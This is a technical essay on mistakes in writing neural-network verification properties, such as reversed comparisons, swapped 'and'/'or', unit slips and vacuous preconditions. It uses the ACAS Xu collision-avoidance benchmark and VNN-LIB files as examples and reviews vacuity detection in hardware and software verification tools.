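An author can get this half right by reversing the comparisons but leaving the "or". The file then describes any input at which the score for clear of conflict is no higher than at least one other score. For example, a network might score clear of conflict at 30 and the other advisories at 40, 50, 10 and 20. It correctly advises a turn, because 10 is the lowest score, but the verifier reports a violation because 30 is below 40. Only a network that scores clear of conflict strictly higher than every other advisory at every input would pass.

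If the author keeps the "and" but reverses the comparisons, the file describes an input at which clear of conflict has the *highest* score, which property 2 forbids for a distant, slow intruder. In a head-on encounter, clear of conflict may well be the worst option and so correctly have the highest score, so a sensible network is likely to trigger a false alarm. If a network advises clear of conflict in part of the region but never ranks it last, the verifier will wrongly report that the intended property holds.

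The precondition stays as it is. An author who also negates the input bounds sends the verifier to look everywhere except the head-on encounter.

### "And" and "or" in image robustness

For an image, the requirement is usually that the correct class keeps the highest score. With three classes, of which the first is correct, this means

> Y0 > Y1 and Y0 > Y2

A failure occurs when at least one other class scores as high, so this time the file needs an "or":

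```
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

An author who uses property 3 as a template will naturally put each comparison in its own assertion, which turns the "or" into an "and". Suppose the network gives an altered image the scores 2, 3 and 1, and so wrongly assigns it to the second class.

> 3 ≥ 2 or 1 ≥ 2: true, so the verifier can report the failure
>
> 3 ≥ 2 and 1 ≥ 2: false, so the verifier ignores it

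The mistaken file covers only inputs where *every* other class scores at least as high as the correct one. With ten classes, the correct class could rank ninth on every image and the verifier would still return unsat. Testing the template on a two-class classifier would not reveal the error, because there is only one comparison. Checking the condition against scores from a known misclassification would reveal it, for example 2, 3, 1 where the first class is correct.

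Both layouts are common enough that someone could copy the wrong one. *TorchVNNLIB* reports that about 58 per cent of the properties in the 2024 competition have simple bounds and output constraints joined by "and", while about 24 per cent group their output constraints with "or". Alberti and colleagues' formula has no "or". A robustness property needs an "or" when the file describes a counterexample, but not when it states the desired behaviour.

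The list of alternatives can also be the wrong length. If a script leaves out one class, the verifier never reports a misclassification into that class. If it includes the correct class, the file contains the comparison Y0 ≥ Y0, which is always true, and the verifier reports every image as a failure even when no pixel is allowed to change.

MathWorks avoids the choice between "and" and "or" for several ACAS Xu properties by adding layers to the network. The layers calculate the highest score among the other advisories, using the identity

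> max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

For scores of 2 and 3 this gives 2 + 1 = 3. Three such steps reduce four scores to one, which leaves a single comparison with the score for "clear of conflict". However, the verifier now examines a larger network, and the added layers must also be correct.

### Does the lowest or the highest score win?

Brix and colleagues mix two scoring conventions in an example meant to explain output conditions. ACAS Xu networks advise the action with the lowest score, whereas image classifiers choose the class with the highest. In the example, an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and they write that neither strong left nor strong right should be the worst option. But their formula requires that neither have the lowest score, which in ACAS Xu forbids the network from advising a strong turn to avoid the intruder. The same output condition is reasonable in property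 7, where the aircraft have a large vertical separation and a strong turn is unnecessary.

The example only illustrates the notation. But if somebody turned it into a property file, a network that correctly advised a strong turn would fail, and retraining it to pass would make its advice worse.

When MathWorks reverses the sign of the ACAS Xu outputs, most output conditions need only "maximum" in place of "minimum". Property 1, which limits the score for clear of conflict to 1,500, needs two changes, because multiplying by −1 reverses the comparison as well as the sign of the number. If y is the original score and z = −y the new one, there are four possibilities:

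| What the author changes | Condition on new score | Meaning for original score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and number (correct) | z ≥ −1,500 | y ≤ 1,500 |
| Comparison only | z ≥ 1,500 | y ≤ −1,500 |
| Number only | z ≤ −1,500 | y ≥ 1,500 |
| Neither | z ≤ 1,500 | y ≥ −1,500 |

Changing only one would almost certainly cause false alarms on the existing networks, whose scores in this region stay below 1,500. Changing neither is more dangerous, because a network with a score of 50,000 badly violates property 1 but meets the condition in the last row.

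It is easy to get a sign wrong when rewriting a constraint. *TorchVNNLIB* converts constraints to the form b + Ax ≥ 0, and its first worked example turns X0 ≥ −1 into −1 + X0 ≥ 0, which means X0 ≥ 1. The correct version is 1 + X0 ≥ 0. The program may well be unaffected, since according to the post it stores input bounds as plain lower and upper limits.

For property 2, MathWorks multiplies the outputs by −1 a second time, which restores the original scores. The condition "never the least likely choice" then becomes "never the highest score", which the same maximum-finding layers can handle. The code for property 3 is nearly identical but omits the two lines that reverse the sign of the final layer's weights and biases. If an engineer copied the code for property 2 to check property 3, the program would check that clear of conflict is never the *worst* option in a head-on encounter. The change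 of sign also affects solver settings. In a related example that runs the verifier α,β-CROWN, MathWorks changes the option `loss_reduction_func` from "max" to "min".

### Ties

Suppose the network scores clear of conflict and weak left at 10 each, and everything else higher. Whether this tie violates property 3 depends on how the specification defines a minimal score. CAISAR's tutorial gives two definitions. In its text, clear of conflict is not minimal if its score is greater than *or equal to* at least one other, so the tie is acceptable. In its property file, a score is minimal if it is less than or equal to every other, so the tie is a violation. Vehicle's tutorial requires a minimal score to be strictly lower than the rest, which makes the tie acceptable.

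The right answer depends on what the aircraft's software does with a tie. When several values tie for lowest, common library functions return the first one, and clear of conflict comes first in the ACAS Xu outputs. The cautious choice for property 3 is therefore to count ties as failures, which in a VNN-LIB file means writing `<=` rather than `<`. Brix and colleagues make the same choice for image robustness by requiring the correct class to score strictly higher than the others.

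Numerical limits can need the opposite treatment. The cruise-control property allows an acceleration of exactly −3, so its file correctly defines failure as *below* −3. If the network's last step cuts off its output at −3, hard braking will often produce exactly that value, and with `<=` in the file, the verifier would report a violation each time. Some software cannot distinguish `<` from `<=`. The basic form of Reluplex that Katz and colleagues present handles only =, ≤ and ≥, and the form b + Ax ≥ 0 has no strict version either.

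For most networks the choice makes little difference. Scores vary continuously, so a tie normally occurs only on the boundary between two advisories, and if the network crosses that boundary inside the region, both versions return sat. The choice matters when a network's scores are equal over a wide area. For example, if a damaged network has final-layer weights and biases that are all zero, every advisory scores zero at every input, and the network passes property 3 when the condition uses `<`.

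A strict inequality can also make a small mistake more serious. Both CAISAR and Vehicle define "minimal" by comparing an advisory's score with every score except its own. If an author forgets that exception, CAISAR's definition still works, because it uses "less than or equal to" and every score equals itself. Vehicle's definition requires the score to be strictly lower, which is impossible when a score is compared with itself, so no advisory is ever minimal and property 3 holds for every network.

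### Outputs in the wrong order

VNN-LIB refers to outputs by number, and published descriptions of ACAS Xu list the advisories in different orders. The table shows which advisory each VNN-LIB name would refer to if an author followed each list's order.

| Output | NNV and Vehicle | Katz and colleagues' main text | CAISAR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y0 | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict |
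| Y1 | Weak left | Weak right | Weak left |
| Y2 | Weak right | Strong right | Strong left |
| Y3 | Strong left | Weak left | Weak right |
| Y4 | Strong right | Strong left | Strong right |

NNV and Vehicle give the order as positions in the output. The other two lists are in ordinary prose and may not follow the network's order. Properties 1 to 4 mean the same whichever order is right, because the only output they single out is "clear of conflict", which always comes first.

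Property 9 requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby and ahead to the right. An author who numbers the advisories in the order given in the main text of Katz and colleagues would use Y4 for strong left. In the network, Y4 is strong right, so the file would require a turn towards the intruder's side. This mistake is hard to miss. Katz and colleagues proved the correct property on the network concerned, so every input in the region is a counterexample to the wrong one.

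An indexing mistake matters more in Property 7, which forbids both strong turns (Y3 and Y4). An author who followed either of the prose lists would use Y2 and Y4 instead, so the file would forbid weak right and strong right. A network that wrongly advised strong left but never advised a right turn would then pass.

Counting from one instead of zero causes a similar error. NNV runs in MATLAB, where lists start at one, and its tutorial calls clear of conflict "index 1". In VNN-LIB, where outputs start at Y0, Y1 is weak left. If someone writes property 3 with Y1, the file forbids weak left instead of clear of conflict. A network then passes even if it advises clear of conflict throughout a head-on encounter. The same mistake with strong right would produce Y5, which a type checker would reject because it does not exist.

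An output condition can be reversed when the text and the code list the outputs in different orders. To check property 1, MathWorks adds a layer with two outputs, one equal to zero and the other equal to the clear-of-conflict score plus 1,500. The text mentions zero first and says that the network should always choose the second output. The code puts zero second, so the correct choice is the first output. MathWorks verified the property on all 45 networks, so its hidden helper code presumably checks for the first output. A reader who checked for the second, as the text describes, would get a false alarm on every network.

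### Why false proofs go unnoticed

| Error | Likely verdict | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement not negated | Sat on a sensible network | The counterexample shows acceptable behaviour |
| Requirement not negated, and "sat" read as "satisfied" | Sat, reported as a proof | The supposed proof comes with a counterexample |
| "And" for "or" in robustness | Unsat, even if the network misclassifies images | None |
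| "Or" for "and" in property 3 | Sat | Another advisory has a lower score than clear of conflict |
| Highest score used for lowest in property 3 | Sat if clear of conflict ever ranks last, otherwise unsat | Clear of conflict has the worst score in the counterexample; none if unsat |
| Property 1's condition left unchanged after multiplying outputs by −1 | Unsat | None |
| Ties not counted as failures | Usually correct; unsat on a network with equal scores everywhere | None |
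| Clear of conflict numbered 1 in property 3 | Unsat if weak left never has the lowest score | None |

An error that makes the forbidden set of outputs too large tends to produce a counterexample, often quickly. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV starts its competition runs by trying a fixed number of sample inputs. If almost every input meets a backwards condition, the first sample may be a counterexample. An error that makes the forbidden set too small removes counterexamples, including real ones.

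People's expectations add to the imbalance. An engineer who believes a network is safe will investigate a sat result, correct the file and run it again, but will probably stop at unsat because they expected it. This removes errors that cause false alarms and leaves the dangerous ones that cause false proofs, so after long debugging, most of the errors still in a file may be dangerous ones.

False alarms can also go unnoticed when people expect violations. MathWorks found property 2 violated on 39 of the 45 networks and proved on four, with two timeouts. Suppose an author confused the lowest score with the highest and wrote a file that forbids the network from *advising* clear of conflict when the intruder is distant and slow. Most of the networks would probably violate that too, since clear of conflict is often the right advice in that situation. A list of verdicts would look much the same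 for both files. The scores in the counterexamples would show the difference immediately, but the batch script in NNV's tutorial prints only the verdict and running time for each network.

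## When does a property hold only because it says nothing?

A property of the form "if P(x) then Q(N(x))" applies only to inputs that meet the precondition P. If no input meets P, no input can violate the property, so it is true. Logicians call this vacuous truth. For example, if a hangar is empty, "every aircraft in this hangar has a permit" and "no aircraft in this hangar has a permit" are both true.

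A verifier searches for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. If no input satisfies P, the search finds nothing, regardless of Q or the network. The verifier then returns unsat, which the user reads as "proved". Unsat is the correct answer to the query, so the verifier is not at fault.

Genuine proofs can be fast, so speed alone doesn't show that a proof is empty. When Alberti and colleagues ran property 3 on normalised inputs, the verifier nnenum proved it in 4 seconds, while Marabou and PyRAT timed out after about four minutes. For someone using Marabou or PyRAT, a mistake that left no inputs satisfying the precondition would look like progress, because it would turn a timeout into a proof.

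### A heading of 178 degrees

Property 3 requires the intruder's heading ψ to be at least 3.10 radians, or 177.6 degrees. Suppose an author thinks in degrees, rounds this to 178 and types it into a specification that expects radians. The specification also limits every input to its valid range, so the heading must satisfy

> ψ ≥ 178 and ψ ≤ 3.1416

No number does. After normalisation, the two lines in the VNN-LIB file are

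```
(assert (>= X2 28.33))
(assert (<= X2 0.5))
```

The correct bounds on the other four inputs make no difference, because an input has to meet every constraint at once. The property now holds on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the three on which MathWorks found the real property 3 violated. A reviewer who remembered those violations might become suspicious, but there would be no earlier results to compare with when verifying a new network.

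Without the valid range, the same slip produces a region that does contain inputs. If the author enters 178 to 180, the region runs from 28.33 to 28.65 in network units, whereas headings in training ran from −0.5 to 0.5. An angle of 178 radians is equivalent to about 119 degrees, but the network doesn't wrap angles. It just multiplies the large number by its weights. As with unconverted feet, the verdict could be sat or unsat.

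Adding the valid range therefore makes a false proof certain, where before the verdict was unpredictable. The range is still worth adding, because a program can detect an empty range by comparing two numbers. It is better still if the program compares the author's bounds with the valid range before combining them, and reports the 178 directly.

The contradiction can be hard to see when its two halves are in different places. In the CAISAR specification of property 1 that Alberti and colleagues print, one named condition requires a valid input and another requires the intruder to be distant and slow. If property 3 were laid out the same way, π would be in one definition and 178 in the other, and each could look reasonable alone.

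An author who enters the heading in degrees would probably enter the angle to the intruder in degrees too. Property 3 limits that angle to between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about −3.4 to 3.4 degrees. Read as radians, −3.4 to 3.4 is more than a full circle, so the condition excludes nothing. The empty heading range hides this second mistake because it already excludes every input. If the author corrects only the heading, the property covers intruders in every direction, and the next verdict may well be a false alarm.

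### Swapped bounds and empty boxes

Swapping the lower and upper bounds also leaves no inputs, and normalisation makes this easier to do. Property 3's distances run from −0.3035 to −0.2986. Someone who ignores the minus signs will see 0.2986 as the smaller number and write

```
(assert (>= X0 -0.2986))
(assert (<= X0 -0.3035))
```

Rounding can also leave a property with no inputs to check. To cover only exactly head-on encounters, an author might require a heading of at least 3.1416. If the valid range ends at 3.14159265, a more precise value of π, no valid heading meets that requirement.

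A precondition that gives each input a lower and an upper bound describes a box, and some properties need several boxes joined by "or". Closing the gap in property 3 takes two, because a head-on intruder can have a heading just below π or just above −π. An author might copy the first box and add minus signs:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X2 0.4934) (<= X2 0.5))
  (and (>= X2 -0.4934) (<= X2 -0.5))))
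```

The second box is empty because the author mirrored the interval by changing the signs of its ends without swapping them. The correct interval runs from −0.5 to −0.4934. The precondition still allows inputs, all of them in the first box, so the verifier searches the same region as before and returns the same verdict on every network, although the author believes the gap is closed.

Such alternatives are common after compilation. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey report in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that Vehicle's compiler turned the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries. If no input satisfies a query's precondition, the query returns unsat, just as it would if the network met the requirement, and the property's combined verdict does not show which happened.

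### Three satisfiability checks

A precondition check tests whether any input meets P, regardless of the outputs. If the result is unsat, the property is vacuous. If P contains an "or", the check has to run on each alternative separately; otherwise it will miss the empty box above.

A free-output check removes the network from the query but keeps the input and output constraints, so the outputs can take any values. If the query is still unsat, the property holds for every network, and proving it gives no information about this one. If the query is sat, the solver returns an input and outputs that violate the property. A network with zero weights and suitable biases in its last layer would produce those outputs for every input, so at least one network fails the property.

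This check finds mistakes in the output condition that the precondition check cannot. The cruise-control property requires an acceleration between −3 and 1. An author who reverses the two comparisons but forgets to change "and" to "or" gets

```
(assert (and (< Y0 -3.0) (> Y0 1.0)))
```

No number is both below −3 and above 1, so every network passes, although the precondition is fine. The check would also catch a Vehicle-style definition of "minimal" that leaves out an exception and so requires a score to be strictly lower than itself.

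If a property involves two runs of the same network, the free-output check must also require that equal inputs give equal outputs. Otherwise the check would accept "the same input always gives the same output", which is true of every network.

Finally, a witness check includes the network again and looks for an input that meets both the precondition and the requirement. After a correct proof, every input in the region meets the requirement, so any solution from the precondition check will do, and running the network on it once gives the outputs. The check proves nothing new, but it gives the reviewer a concrete example as well as the verifier's "unsat". The reviewer sees an encounter in feet and radians, with its five scores, and can judge whether the property was meant to cover encounters of that kind. If the scores break the requirement, then the verifier, the network file or the conversion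 between them is at fault.

After a sat result, the witness check can expose a false alarm. For example, if someone forgot to negate the requirement in the cruise-control file, a sensible network violates the property as written at every input in the region, which is a good reason to suspect the file before the network.

| Mistake | Precondition check | Free-output check | Witness check |
|---|---|---|---|
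| Heading at least 178, with the limit of π | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Heading 178 to 180, without the limit | Passes | Passes | Depends on the network |
| One of two boxes empty | Fails if run on each box | Fails if run on each box | Fails if run on each box |
| Cruise control, "and" for "or" | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Cruise control, requirement not negated | Passes | Passes | Fails on a sensible network |

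When the precondition is a single box, the check compares each input's highest lower bound with its lowest upper bound. That takes five comparisons for ACAS Xu and 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. If the precondition links inputs, for example by requiring the intruder to be slower than the ownship, the check becomes one linear program, which is routine to solve at this size. But linear programming solvers usually tolerate violations of around a millionth, and the 3.1416 slip leaves a gap of only about 0.0000012 in network units, so exact arithmetic is safer.

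Disjunctions take more work to check. A disjunction of ten boxes needs ten separate checks, but when a property has several independent "or" conditions, the numbers of options multiply. Twenty conditions with two options each give over a million combinations. A good solver rarely has to try them all, but no known method avoids this growth in every case.

The free-output check adds linear constraints on a few outputs, so its running time grows in the same way. Splitting ReLU nodes makes ordinary verification slow, and this check has none to split. After a proof, the witness check needs one run of the network for each box. After a sat result, trying a few hundred sample inputs will often find one that meets the requirement, but showing that no input does takes another full verification run.

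The two checks that leave out the network don't require special software. Alberti and colleagues describe VNN-LIB as a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose constraint solvers such as Z3. Running such a solver on a complete version 1.0 file without the ONNX network performs the free-output check, because nothing connects the outputs to the inputs. Deleting the output constraints first gives the precondition check. Version 2.0 files need some translation because they declare the network.

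A threshold that the network cannot reach, like property 1's unconverted 1,500, passes all of these checks, because some other network could exceed it.

### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s with model checkers, programs that check a formula against every possible run of a chip design. A typical formula is "every request is followed by an acknowledgement". If a mistake in the model means that no request ever occurs, the formula passes without testing the circuit that sends acknowledgements.

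*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that controls AI agents, traces the term "vacuity" to Beer and colleagues (2001), who identified formulas that pass because the "if" part never occurs and gave an efficient way to detect them. For a formula that holds properly, they proposed showing the user an "interesting witness", a run on which the formula holds for a non-trivial reason. In the example, that would be a run with a request and its acknowledgement.

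They also reported that, in their work at IBM, typically 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's surroundings. The figure summarizes one group's experience and is not a controlled count. It covers only first runs, before anyone has cleaned up the formulas, and chip designs differ a lot from networks with five inputs. Still, it suggests that competent specialists write vacuous properties quite often.

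Kupferman and Vardi (2003) gave a broader definition, under which a formula holds vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the result. To test a part, replace it with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and check again. For a network property, replacing the requirement with "false" gives

> for all x, if P(x) then false

This holds exactly when no input meets P, so it is equivalent to the precondition check. If it fails, the counterexample is an input that meets P. Because the original property holds, that input also meets the requirement, which makes it an interesting witness.

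The broader definition also covers harmless cases when applied to other parts of a property. Property 3 holds if at least one of four advisories scores lower than clear of conflict. If strong left always scores lower on some network, the other three comparisons have no effect, and the proof counts as vacuous even though the network behaves as intended. Likewise, if a network meets the requirement on every input, including those outside the precondition, the precondition has no effect because the network satisfies a stronger property than the one the author wrote.

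Users of model checkers also find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless, as Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. Most detection algorithms make small changes to the specification, a form of mutation. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) add in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for a result of no interest. They recommend a narrower test, temporal antecedent failure, which extends the idea of an "if" part that never occurs to cover sequences of events. In their experience it always indicated a problem, and testing for it added negligible running time.

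A property of a single network evaluation has no sequence of events, so the nearest equivalent is an empty precondition. That is a good reason to treat an empty precondition as an error that stops the run, and to leave the broader kinds of vacuity as optional warnings.

### Which tools give a warning?

According to *Bounded Loops*, vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers. Several tools for verifying ordinary programs also have it, often under the name "smoke test". *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works in Frama-C/WP, a verifier for C code. In one example, a function returns its argument unchanged. Its specification requires the argument to be both below zero and above zero, and states that the result is 42. The verifier proves the whole specification. With smoke tests switched on, it also tries to prove "false"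 from the preconditions, succeeds, and warns the user.

Blanchard and colleagues tried this on industrial software with over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. The tool generated 2,350 smoke tests, which added about 20 minutes, or 8 per cent, to a proof that took over four hours. Of these, 37 failed, all because of unreachable code that the project's assumptions justified. None of the 513 tests on preconditions and similar assumptions failed. This is consistent with IBM's 20 per cent, because the team had used smoke tests throughout the project and had already removed the early mistakes.

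A smoke test in Frama-C/WP can miss a contradiction because the prover may run out of time before finding it. With a limit of one second instead of two, the solver found only one of the six failures that had depended on it. Preconditions on neural network inputs are usually much simpler, and for boxes or linear constraints, a check for contradictions always gives a definite answer.

Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an optional setting, `warn-contradictory-assumptions`. The SPARK language has a similar switch, `--proof-warnings`, according to *handling of smoke detection in sessions*, an entry in Why3's issue tracker. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes another approach that checks which constraints the solver needed for its unsat answer. In the degrees example, it would need only the two heading bounds. A proof that uses neither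 the network nor the requirement is vacuous, and the list of constraints also points the author to the faulty line.

Why3, the program-verification platform on which CAISAR is built, has a smoke detector with two active settings. An older manual for Why3 explains that "top" takes each proved goal and tries to prove its negation. This finds contradictions in the background assumptions but misses an empty precondition, because a vacuous goal is true and its negation is false. The "deep" setting keeps the goal's premises and negates only the conclusion. For a network property, it would try to prove

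> for all x, if P(x) then not Q(N(x))

If both "if P then Q" and "if P then not Q" hold, no input can meet P. Checking the second property means searching for an input that meets both P and Q, which is the witness check. The manual's example joins the premise and the negated conclusion with "and" instead of "if … then". That formula is false when no input meets the premise, so the detector could never prove it and would miss the case it is meant to catch. The manual's explanation fits "if … then", so the mistake is probably only in the printed example.

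CAISAR's users do not necessarily get this protection. The smoke detector is part of Why3's `replay` command, which reruns stored proofs, and Alberti and colleagues mention no test for empty preconditions in their account of how CAISAR translates a specification and sends it to verifiers. Daggitt and colleagues' algorithm for Vehicle also lacks such a test. It negates a "for all" property, compiles the result into satisfiability queries and negates the combined answer, so a property with an empty precondition comes out true. Both tools could check the precondition before any verifier runs, because they already have it in a form they can analyse. They could then report the contradiction in the units used in the specification, as a heading of at least 178 and at most 3.1416.

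## How often do such errors occur in published properties?

The cases below are case reports and cannot show how often specification errors occur. Measuring a rate would require a defined sample of properties, a record of what each author intended, and an agreed way of counting errors, and these cases have none of these. Most come from comparing several published accounts of the ACAS Xu properties.

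Even counting the errors is awkward, because one mistake can affect many properties or instances. The annual competition calls each pairing of a property with a network an instance. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, the ten ACAS Xu properties become 186 instances, and one wrong number in property 3 would affect 45 of them. Scripts generate many of the other properties. The safeNLP benchmark, which tests sentence classifiers, has 1,080 properties of the same form, so a reversed comparison in its script could count as one error or as 1,080.

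### Fifteen extra instances

The biggest change to the ACAS Xu properties since 2017 is in the networks they apply to. Katz and colleagues listed the networks as part of each property. Property 1 covered all 45, property 2 covered the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn, and properties 3 and 4 each covered 42. The competition runs all four on every network, which adds 15 instances. MathWorks did the same and published each verdict:

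| Property | Networks in 2017 | Verdicts in 2017 | Networks added | MathWorks' verdicts on the added networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 0 | |
| 2 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 9 | 4 proved, 5 violated |
| 3 | 42 | 42 proved | 3 | 3 violated |
| 4 | 42 | 42 proved | 3 | 3 violated |

Adding networks for properties 3 and 4 was a deliberate choice, which Kaulen and colleagues say follows later work by the original authors. It also suits a competition. Brix and colleagues point out that the organisers generally know the right answer only when somebody has produced a valid counterexample, and they suggest that every benchmark should include some violated properties. Without the added networks, a broken tool that answered "unsat" to everything would get full marks on properties 3 and 4, because both always hold on their original networks.

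The extra verdicts can mislead people who read them as safety results. NNV's tutorial presents property 3 as a safety requirement and runs it on all 45 networks, without mentioning that the property's definition excludes three of them. Someone who follows the tutorial could conclude that those three networks need retraining, although their violations are probably false alarms.

Property 2 says that clear of conflict should never be the worst option for a distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues attributed its 35 violations to the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory, which on those networks was always a turn. In the nine added networks, the previous advisory was clear of conflict, so the same tendency should favour it. MathWorks nevertheless found violations on five of them, N(1,2) to N(1,6), which a check limited to the original scope would have missed. The 2017 explanation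 does not cover these five. They could result from a fault in the networks or from the property being too strict in another way, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which.

In total, MathWorks reports 47 violations in 186 instances, which sounds alarming for a collision-avoidance system. They break down as follows:

- 34 are violations of property 2 on its original networks, the kind of behaviour that Katz and colleagues accepted.
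- 11 are on the added networks.
- One is property 8, where Katz and colleagues had already found a real fault.
- One is property 7, the ban on strong turns, on which Reluplex had timed out.

So only two of the 47 are violations that fall within the property's original scope and that its authors had not explained. Property 7 was unchanged, and its new verdict came from a tool that could complete the check.

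Time limits also explain a mismatch in the totals for property 2. On the original networks, MathWorks found 34 violations and Katz and colleagues found 35, but MathWorks also had two timeouts, on N(3,3) and N(4,2). In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, five tools mark property 2 on N(4,2) with "(h)", apparently for "holds", which fits the single proof from 2017. A reviewer who sees two different totals should compare the networks and time limits before suspecting the property.

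Matching these results requires knowing that the first number in a network's file name is the advisory. NNV's script shows this order, because its first index runs from 1 to 5 and its second from 1 to 9, and there are five advisories and nine time values.

### A wrong speed and a distance out of range

For property 4, where a slower intruder is flying away from the ownship, CAISAR and the 2017 definition both give an intruder speed of 700 to 800 feet per second. MathWorks' table differs from both, listing 0 to 400. The wrong numbers probably came from the next row of the table, since property 5 does have an intruder speed of 0 to 400.

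The mistake may be only in the table, because MathWorks' code loads its bounds from a separate file. MathWorks proved property 4 on the same 42 networks as Katz and colleagues, but this result doesn't show which range the verifier used, because those networks might satisfy the property at either range.

Someone who wrote a new property file from the table would be checking different encounters. In network units, the correct range is 0.083 to 0.167 and the table's range is −0.5 to −0.167. The two do not overlap, so a proof for one does not apply to the other. The ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, so it gains on the intruder at 200 to 500 feet per second under the 2017 definition and at 600 to 1,200 under the table's.

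In the original paper by Katz and colleagues, property 6 requires the output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, but the networks are meant to handle distances only up to 60,760 feet. The same paper uses 60,760 in properties 7, 8 and 10. MathWorks' table, published about nine years later, still has 62,000 for property 6.

The extra 1,240 feet did no harm here. Katz and colleagues and MathWorks both proved property 6 on the one network it applies to, N(1,1), and a proof over the larger range also covers the intended one. If another network violated the property only at 61,500 feet, the result would be a false alarm. CAISAR's version also requires every input to be valid. If the valid range stops at 60,760 feet, CAISAR and MathWorks are checking slightly different regions under the same property number.

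The English descriptions are less accurate than the numbers. In their introduction, Katz and colleagues say they proved that the networks always advise clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away. MathWorks similarly describes property 6 as covering any two aircraft more than 12,000 feet apart with no vertical separation and a previous advisory of clear of conflict. But property 6 covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.005 radians, on one side, of exactly opposite to the ownship's, which is less than a thousandth of all headings. It also excludes every intruder within 40 degrees of straight ahead. Property 10, the other "far away" property, is similarly narrow, and each applies to a single network.

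The short description of property 10, "for a far away intruder, the network advises clear of conflict", can mislead readers about N(4,5). MathWorks proved property 10 on this network, so clear of conflict is always the best option for the distant intruders that the property covers. It also found property 2 violated there, so for at least one distant intruder, clear of conflict is the worst option. The two results are compatible because property 10 requires an intruder speed of at least 600 feet per second and property 2 a speed of at most 60.

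Four of the ten properties (2, 3, 4 and 6) have changed scope, appear with different numbers in different places, or contain a bound outside the valid range. This is not a 40 per cent error rate, because the changes of scope were intentional, the speed may be wrong only in a table, and the extra distance made a proof slightly stronger than necessary. None of the four is known to have produced a false proof.

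### Why competitions leave few corrections on record

A competition in which several tools run the same files is probably a good place to find faulty properties, though participants find many of them before the results come out. Brix and colleagues tell people who propose a benchmark to expect questions and requests for changes while the tool developers work on supporting it. A file that crashes a tool or on which two tools disagree will get attention, but nobody has a reason to ask about a file that every tool reads without trouble and reports as unsat.

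Some benchmarks also filter their properties, which can remove errors without anyone noticing them. The ViT benchmark tests transformer-based image classifiers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developers dropped every image for which an attack could find a counterexample and every image that a simple method could prove robust. They wanted instances that were neither too easy to break nor too easy to prove. But a faulty property is often very easy to break or prove. If the radius were a hundred times too small, the simple method would probably succeed and the filter would discard the instance. This protects the benchmark, but the error is never counted.

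Other errors could occur outside the property files. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so ml4acopf, a benchmark on electrical power grids, includes part of its requirement in the network file. Extra layers calculate how badly a prediction violates the physical constraints, and the VNN-LIB file only has to limit the result. A wrong sign in those layers would be a specification error, but a reviewer who checked only the VNN-LIB files would miss it.

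Errors in the surrounding documents are easier to find. The 2025 competition report describes one network for its TinyImageNet benchmark and then gives a time limit "for each of the two models". Somebody probably copied the phrase from the description of the CIFAR100 benchmark, which does have two networks. In Roy and colleagues' paper on VNN-LIB 2.0, the first example of a version 1.0 file, as printed, bounds each input between 0.0 and 0.0, which leaves a single point to check. A parser would reject the same lines for a missing closing bracket, but not for the bounds.

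No published verdict depends on either slip. But like the wrong speed range in the Vehicle tutorial, both were made by people who know these tools and formats as well as anybody. Ordinary users probably sometimes make such mistakes in files that do matter, though these examples don't show how often.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For a comparison from another field, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research systems in which several computers cooperate over an unreliable network. The systems' developers had already written machine-checked proofs that the core code was correct. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and tested the running systems.

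They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although such bugs are common in unverified systems. The problems were in the assumptions on which the proofs relied.

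For a neural network, the closest match to the 11 bugs in connecting code would be a mistake in the code that normalises inputs or in the conversion to ONNX. The three specification bugs are a more direct comparison. They make up about a fifth of the bugs found, but that doesn't mean a fifth of specifications are wrong, because the study did not count how many specification statements were right. Three research prototypes are also a small sample, and a distributed system needs a far longer specification than five input ranges and a comparison of scores.

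Even so, the study is better evidence than the ACAS Xu cases in one respect, because it searched for errors instead of waiting for a strange verdict to reveal them. IBM's estimate that a fifth of formulas passed vacuously in first runs also came from routine checking. Both efforts found specification errors that a successful proof had not ruled out.

### The errors most likely to be missing

False proofs are probably under-reported compared with false alarms, because a false alarm gives people something to investigate. Some invented numbers show how much this could distort the record. Suppose published properties contain 100 errors, of which 50 cause false alarms and 50 cause false proofs. If people notice 80 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the false proofs, the result is:

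| | Noticed | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 40 | 10 |
| False proofs | 5 | 45 |

The reported cases alone would make false alarms seem eight times as common as false proofs, but false proofs would outnumber false alarms by more than four to one among the errors still in use.

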